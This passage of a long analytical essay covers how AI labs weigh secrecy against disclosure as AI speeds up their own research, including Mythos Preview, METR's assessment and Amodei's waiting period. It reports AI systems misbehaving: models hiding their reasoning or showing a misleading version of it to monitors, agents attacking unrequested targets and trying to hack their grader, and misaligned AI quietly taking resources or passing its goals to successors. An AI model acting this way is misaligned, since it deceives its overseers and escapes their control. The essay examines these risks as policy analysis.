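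Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from everyone else largely because of its skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

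Mythos Preview scored 83 percent in a test on known flaws in real open-source software, compared with 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not solve a similar exercise on a network that runs industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

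Anthropic expected such abilities to spread to other developers' models before long, and wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible first. Willison (2026) accepted this reasoning on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. A delay of a few months helps even if every rival catches up, because the fixes remain in place.

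Anthropic also considered whether the model might start a feedback loop in AI research. Its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for AI that compresses about two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. By Anthropic's own measure, its models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend into earlier and later periods.

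Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, since new ideas also require computing power to test, and that doubling the pace would take about ten times the observed gain in productivity. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30 percent. (Solving 40^*e* = 2 gives *e* ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.)

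Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required it to withhold the model. Some people saw this as a failure of the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier. What do I think?* thought Anthropic might simply have meant that the danger came from specific threats the model posed, rather than from an overly powerful general intelligence.

Anthropic's conduct supports the commenter. After a 24-hour review of whether Mythos Preview might damage internal systems, it let its staff use an early version of the model widely from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If Anthropic had feared that the model would set off a takeoff, it should have restricted its own researchers first, since they could use it to build a successor. It should also have hesitated to give the model to Google and Microsoft, even under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

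Anthropic's next steps also fit a fear of misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company had invited about 150 more organizations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could to release models of this level to everyone, but first needed safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. It later released a stronger model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The safeguards make the public model less useful to hackers but do little to slow a takeoff.

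Anthropic withheld details of the advances behind the recent jump in its models' abilities because they were "research-sensitive", though it told external reviewers more than it told the public. These details matter more for takeoff than access to the model does. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, who told it that they had received no significant help from AI. Outsiders would need the details to check that AI had not caused the acceleration, but a rival could presumably use them to catch up. Anthropic didn't say whether it was more concerned about speeding up the field or about losing its lead. It also redacted parts of a separate risk report on the model.

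In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described Mythos Preview as proof that AI models already posed real risks to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting autonomously might come not long after. Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could already do, though Amodei also saw it as a sign of what was coming.

### Hassabis's changing case for openness

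Demis Hassabis privately warned Musk in 2016 that open-sourcing AI might be dangerous, but DeepMind continued to publish much of its own research. In 2022 it announced that its AlphaFold system had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, and it made the technology freely available. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

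Chinchilla was a more difficult case. The study showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently, and explained how to get more ability from the same computing power. In interview passages reproduced in *Linkpost TIME article*, Hassabis said DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use the findings to release more powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

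Anyone worried about a takeoff has good reason to withhold such a result, because it immediately helps every developer who already has the hardware. DeepMind's defense is only partly convincing, because although some other laboratories knew about the inefficiency, the careless ones may not have.

Hassabis became more cautious in public after ChatGPT appeared. In Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023), he said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilization, and compared some developers to experimenters who don't realize their materials are dangerous. DeepMind had not yet released its own chatbot, Sparrow. Hassabis attributed the delay to unfinished work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

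*Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's notes on an interview, summarizes Hassabis's views on openness as of August 2024. He considered openness almost always good, with an exception for technology that can do both great good and great harm, including AGI. He called releasing weights "a one-way door" and thought sharing was fine at the time but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems could act more independently.

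According to *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, Hassabis proposed a compromise: release the weights only of models about a year behind the frontier. The listener thought Google DeepMind was already roughly doing this with Gemma, its family of open models.

This compromise works best if takeoff is gradual, because governments and companies then have a year to learn what the best closed models can do before anyone can download something similar. But if a laboratory builds human-level AI in January and takeoff lasts three months, its AI will be far beyond human level by April. The open human-level model will not appear until the following January, nine months after the takeoff ended, so keeping it closed would not protect anyone from that takeoff.

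Hassabis seems to expect a gradual transformation. In Google DeepMind's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis*, he predicted that AI would change society ten times as much as the industrial revolution and ten times as fast, over about a decade. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he acknowledged that open source sped up progress and asked how to keep bad actors from misusing it. His stated reason for holding work back is that dangerous people will be able to do more as AGI approaches.

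### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had interviewed seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals. The report said the purpose was to keep a competitive edge, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

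ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and papers in which Gemini compared badly with a competitor. Researchers also said the company had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one current researcher could not imagine the company today publishing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the basis of OpenAI's GPT models.

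Hassabis's warning about AGI could justify delaying a paper like the one on transformers, but not suppressing an unflattering comparison, which helps customers choose a model and is of little use to a careless developer trying to build one. It also cannot justify hiding weaknesses in a rival's system, unless criminals could exploit them before the rival fixed them.

A six-month delay also does little to protect against a distant danger. If AGI is four years away, a paper that Google DeepMind delays by six months will still be public for three and a half years before AGI arrives. The delay is much more useful to a company that releases a new model every few months, because the company can use the method in a product before competitors can copy it.

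The new rules also came earlier than Hassabis's forecast would suggest. In August 2024 he thought openness would become dangerous in two to four years, or August 2026 at the earliest, but the company had tightened its rules by April 2025. He had also mentioned more independent AI as a trigger, and such systems were improving. But the employees who spoke to the Financial Times described the change as driven by products.

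Google was slow to share safety information in the same period. In 2024 it promised to publish assessments of its models' risks and to disclose whether outside groups had tested them. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later. British lawmakers accused it of a breach of trust (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Rivals can learn little from a model card about how to build a stronger model, so fear of takeoff would not explain the delay.

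Google DeepMind still shares work that doesn't threaten Gemini. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis discussed the importance of publishing protein structures predicted by AI. In July 2026 Google signed the industry's letter in defense of open weights. Sharing AlphaFold and Gemma fits Hassabis's principles, since AlphaFold is a specialized scientific tool and he wanted open models like Gemma to lag behind the frontier. It also fits Google's interests, because neither release gives away the company's best general model.

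### Consistency and cost

At both companies, concern about AI's future came before the restrictions. Hassabis wrote his email nine years before the new publication rules, and Anthropic says many of its staff have believed in very rapid progress since its future founders worked on scaling laws in 2019. But none of these beliefs was a forecast of sudden takeoff, and the companies' later decisions did not always follow from them.

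Anthropic became more willing to release its models as it came to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2022 it held Claude back, partly because the model was more capable than any the public could use. Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be as little as one to two years away, and by then Anthropic was selling some of the most capable models in the world. Its policy on sharing methods was more consistent, and either a wish not to speed up AI or a wish to stay ahead of competitors would explain it.

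Google DeepMind became more secretive as Hassabis came to see AGI as close. In 2024 he said he would not be surprised if it came within ten years, and in May 2026 he said it might take four years or less (Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026)). Over the same period, Gemini became central to Google's competition with OpenAI, so a company with no view about AGI would probably have become more secretive too.

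Anthropic's 2022 decision is the best evidence that either company gave up something important to avoid accelerating AI. Restricting Mythos Preview also cost Anthropic money, but the free credits cost less to provide than their face value. Anthropic also used the program to invite the rest of the industry to help it "set the standards". Google DeepMind's secrecy mainly hurt its scientists, who lost recognition for their work, while Google kept the advantage.

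Hassabis had once tried to gain more control over such decisions. He and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to help separate DeepMind from Google, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) gives this account from Hassabis's biographer, Mallaby. He also described the common criticism that Hassabis's determination to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission. An independent DeepMind would not have had to protect Google's products, but like OpenAI, it would still have needed money for computing power.

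## Should a laboratory that expects rapid self-improvement reveal more or less?

Some people have based detailed advice on a forecast of sudden takeoff, though neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind used one to defend its early secrecy. The people giving this advice expect AI systems to take over AI research and speed it up so much that one laboratory could pull far ahead of the rest within months. Some conclude that this laboratory should guard its secrets like a weapons program, and others that it should let the public see what it has built.

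### Aschenbrenner's case for state-level security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for concealment in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He estimated that better algorithms about triple what developers can get from the same computing power each year, which would add up to a gain of roughly 100,000 times over ten years. He thought that once AI could do the work of human researchers, a company could run millions of copies and make those ten years of progress in one year or less.

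A theft at that stage could decide who led the world. The leader's algorithms would help a rival as much as a computing cluster many times larger, and a rival that copied the weights of the first automated researcher could start its own takeoff almost immediately. In 2024 Aschenbrenner worried more about the algorithms, because he believed laboratories were already discovering the methods that AGI would use and were guarding them poorly. He thought no private company could keep out China's intelligence services without government help. He wanted isolated data centers, secure research buildings and strict staff vetting. He also expected the US government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

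A shortage of computing power made Alexander less worried about open weights in 2026, but it offers little reassurance here because a government may have large data centers of its own. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety, since the leader could use some of it for something like Bostrom's pause.

Aschenbrenner took an example from nuclear physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could be used to sustain a chain reaction. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and judged it unsuitable, and the German program relied on heavy water, which was scarce. In Aschenbrenner's telling, Fermi's silence kept the Germans from noticing the mistake. But Bothe's error survived because he had no outside result to compare with his own, and a laboratory that develops AGI in isolation would also lack outside results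 that could expose its mistakes.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late 2026, some laboratory employees wanted to withhold the strongest models from the public as well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many staff at the two companies no longer believed these models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get products for business, science or mathematics, but not the models themselves. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether.

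These employees worried more about controlling the models than about Chinese spies. Mills's sources said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

That is a good reason not to release a model, but it is also a reason not to use it internally, where it may have access to the company's code and training runs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already done damage outside a laboratory, in an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Internal use makes more sense if the main danger is misuse, because a company can choose its staff more carefully than its customers.

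A company that cared only about beating its competitors would also want a period of exclusive use, whatever it thought about safety. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex. He wrote that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that it had made his team so much more productive that they moved some plans forward by six months.

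### Kokotajlo and Apollo Research on AGI built in secret

Kokotajlo predicted in 2019 that the leading companies would become secretive. In April 2025, he argued against this in an essay titled *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expected that, by default, a company would keep its first AGI secret for months, and that only its leaders, security staff and a few research teams would know what the system could do.

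He thought this would make a loss of control more likely. A small group, under pressure to keep going, would have to judge whether the AI had the goals its developers intended. Many more scientists work outside the company than in it, and they might notice an error that the insiders had missed or talked themselves into ignoring. Bostrom had also warned that developers deceive themselves about safety. Kokotajlo added that outsiders could not object to a group using AGI to gain power if they didn't know the AGI existed.

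Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, developed both concerns the same month in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which examined internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work. In one scenario, a company uses a misaligned AI in its research, and the AI passes its goals on to its successors or takes resources without anyone noticing. In the other, the AI stays obedient and the company gains enormous economic or political power through automated research. Until then, the public had been able to follow AI progress roughly through product releases. If a company improved its AI internally and released nothing, the public would lose that information when it mattered most.

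Apollo recommended that companies apply their safety rules to internal models, limit who and what could use them, share selected information with governments and prepare for emergencies together. It did not ask companies to publish everything. These measures would give officials some warning, but they would do less to reassure people who feared that officials themselves might seize power with the AI's help.

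Kokotajlo argues for openness even though he expects a fast takeoff. In November 2026, he and his colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A few months earlier, Kokotajlo had given such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029. He had become more convinced of the premise he shared with Aschenbrenner, but still disagreed with him about secrecy.

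Aschenbrenner and Lifland disagree mainly about what a lead can achieve. Aschenbrenner thought a protected American lead could give enough time to make AI safe. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He wants an immediate pause in AI research and an agreement with China. If he is right, hiding the leader's methods cannot provide enough time, and each country needs a way to check that the other has slowed down. If alignment takes only six months, the secrecy Aschenbrenner wanted might be enough.

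### Amodei's embedded evaluators

Amodei tried to combine secrecy with outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the entire internet.

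He proposed three steps.

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

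Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Outsiders who test only a finished model may be looking for faults it has learned to hide.

In October, Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the unpublished information and publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

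David Karpf doubted that this would work without the government. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the penalties can be severe. Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, he argued, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought the arrangement resembled the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). He also quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

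METR has since shown some independence. It told readers when Anthropic had removed important evidence from its report, which a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to do. But it could not make Anthropic restore the evidence or stop training a model. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to make evaluators compulsory, which would partly meet Karpf's objection. The evaluators would still need pay and career prospects that don't depend on pleasing the companies they inspect.

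### The waiting period

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The risk assessments would cover models that companies use only internally, and the government could block internal training or use as well as public releases.

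Under the speed limit he proposed, a company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an expert agency could lengthen it substantially. He wanted to prevent what he called "full RSI", in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes a passage in which he compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

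The company can continue research with its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast and the company must wait *W* days to use it, the work done during the wait would have taken *W*/*f* days with the new model, so the company loses *W*(1 − 1/*f*) days. A 60-day wait therefore delays research by 10 days if the new model makes it 20 percent faster, 30 days if it doubles the speed, and 54 days if it makes research ten times as fast. This assumes the next model is not ready before the wait ends. A waiting period thus delays research little while each model is only slightly better for research than the last, and delays it more in the sudden takeoff the wait is meant to prevent.

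Lifland estimated the total delay over many models, as did Gould and Bostock. Both estimates used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so they do not independently confirm each other.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 day wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 day wait) |
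| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety research "even an extra year or two." On these estimates, his initial waiting period would add about four months. Lifland also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. If it applied only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades, unless the regulator judged them together.

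Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment that it might extend. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that a takeoff might take six more generations of Claude. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

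Anthropic also postponed the start of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company planned to use the extra weeks partly to protect the next model's weights. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland pointed out that Anthropic's other research would continue, and estimated the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. Both can be right, since a company can give up a large part of its lead without slowing the whole field much.

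### Patel's proposal to release models first

Amodei's waiting period would require a company to show the new model only to evaluators and regulators. Two days after Amodei's essay, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Under that rule, Anthropic's staff could not have begun using Mythos Preview for research in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In November, Jacob Brinton had proposed a similar rule without the 90-day minimum in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, hoping that people could at least witness an intelligence explosion if one occurred.

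Patel's main argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, he argues, they cannot be trusted to notice AI agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. Any mistake would also pass to a more capable system. He compares the company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous to take to the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

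He also thinks companies will release less if nobody makes them release more. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and training for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps with AI research. Each release may also provoke a backlash from people who fear for their jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about current sales. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic itself accounted for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the year.

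The comparison between public and internal use is weaker for misuse than for loss of control. A perfectly obedient model that would help anyone design a virus would be far too dangerous to release, but a small team of trustworthy researchers might use it safely. The company could also watch a few thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. Patel's argument is convincing when the company fears that the model will deceive the company's own staff, which many of the employees who spoke to Mills also feared.

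Even then, the argument only shows that the company should not use the model for self-improvement. It does not show that the company must release the model, because the company could instead prove to outside evaluators that a release would be safe. To justify requiring a release, Patel has to rely on its other benefits. He expects a release to help developers find and fix alignment problems, alert governments, keep one company from gaining too much power and make the race less intense.

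AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts that 90 days without trouble would be good evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. One of Patel's own exceptions weakens that evidence by letting companies train the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models. Customers would then never see how the model behaves in the work that worries Patel most. A model that recognizes when people are watching might also behave well with customers and badly in a data center.

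Releasing a model could also help the rivals Aschenbrenner feared. They could train their own models on its answers, even if it refused to discuss AI research, and they would not have to obey an American waiting period. Because a company could not use its new model for research until 90 days after release, it would have a strong incentive to release the model before the safeguards were ready. Patel wants companies to take the time to build safeguards, so his rule would need someone other than the company to decide when a model was ready for release.

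### Secret methods and public risks

The arguments for secrecy and disclosure partly concern different information. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect algorithms and weights, which would let a rival build or run the same AI. Kokotajlo and Apollo wanted outsiders to know what a company's AI could do, how the company used it and why the company thought it safe. A laboratory could often protect the first kind of information while disclosing the second. For example, it could announce that it had an AI able to replace its researchers, and describe the tests the AI had failed, without explaining how to train such an AI.

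News of a new capability can tell competitors what is possible, as Sutskever pointed out, and Bostrom feared it would make them race harder. But even if the company kept the capability secret, its own staff would know about it, and a foreign intelligence service might too. The people most likely not to know would be legislators, independent scientists and the public, who could do little to copy the AI but might be able to object to its use.

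A harder problem is that evidence of a risk may also reveal secret methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best test of this so far. METR freely published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard even to describe some of the removed material without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

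Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers could therefore learn what METR had concluded but not judge whether another conclusion fit the evidence better. Kokotajlo's outside scientists would be most useful when the evidence is uncertain. By keeping its methods secret and making the risks public, Anthropic gives a few evaluators the job he wanted many people to do. This makes Karpf's doubts about the evaluators' independence more important.

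Some information about power, such as how much of its computing a company devotes to self-improvement, concerns neither training methods nor capabilities. Knowing that amount would help outsiders see whether a takeoff had started and who controlled it. Anthropic treats information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, so Patel had to take his figures from an investment fund's letter. A company could publish the share of its computing power that goes to AI research without revealing any algorithm, though competitors might still learn something about its plans.

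Disclosure also has to come early enough for someone to act. METR published its assessment on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had given METR's team access. Anthropic's voluntary wait lasts two weeks, so the company could use a new model to develop its successor before a similar report appeared. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the report, but probably not for Congress to pass a law in response. In a takeoff lasting months, the warning would matter only if a regulator already had the power to stop the company from using the model.

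## What do OpenAI and Anthropic disclose now that AI speeds up their research?

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both said publicly that AI is speeding up their research. They have published figures on how much of the work AI does and how quickly their models are improving, but they have withheld training methods, some of their strongest models and a discovery about encryption. A company that feared a fast takeoff would likely hide anything that helps a rival build self-improving AI, be open about how close it was to building such AI itself, and use its newest models cautiously in its own research.

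### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its first detailed account of how AI speeds up its research, on 4 June. Marina Favaro wrote it with Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director at the time of GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

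A task with a fixed measure of success gives better evidence. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times faster.

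Claude can also run a whole project if people choose the problem. Anthropic asked a group of agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

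A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20 percent of the time. Claude can often improve on a bad decision, but these results don't show that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

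The work that people still do may limit how fast research goes, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic had already found that its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. Favaro and Clark thought the most likely future was one in which AI does most of the research and people still set its direction. They considered full recursive self-improvement plausible, but said they had no good intuitions about what that world would look like.

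They added that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". A customer who reads that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code may well decide to buy it. The figures would do little to help a rival train a better model, so publishing them was consistent with both a fear of takeoff and a wish to sell Claude.

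### How METR measured the acceleration

Engineers can write eight times as much code without their models improving any faster, so METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tried to measure how fast the models were improving. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

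For the new assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to that of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

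METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

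METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

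AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's narrower conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at work without clear right answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. That reading does not hold once unreleased internal models are included. People who followed AI through product releases would have missed part of the acceleration, as Apollo Research had warned in 2025.

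### The evidence METR could not publish

METR saw data on each stage of training and forecasts of a future model's performance. Anthropic then removed most of the key evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the full version.

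She tried to work out how productive AI must have made Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double.

1. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of the training methods. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
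2. Researchers need computing power to test new methods. If labor and computing power matter equally, the gain in labor must be the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold productivity gain from its internal models, which is close to her estimate. But in April, Anthropic had assumed that doubling the pace of progress would require about a fortyfold rise in productivity. On that assumption, a twelvefold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Both figures are within the range METR considered plausible.

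The two assumptions lead to very different takeoffs. If AI eventually made researchers 100 times as productive, Anthropic's April assumption implies that models would improve about 2.4 times as fast as they did before AI began to help. Cotra's first two steps imply 5.5 times as fast, though her third step would reduce this. In the subtitle of her post, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, naively extrapolating it "implies superintelligence within a year". Evidence about bottlenecks would help readers choose between these forecasts, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of that evidence.

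Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still plausible. A competitor could use an account of what holds back Anthropic's research to decide where to spend money. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Legislators could then read the full report without Anthropic having to publish it, though they might need expert help to interpret it.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

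Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

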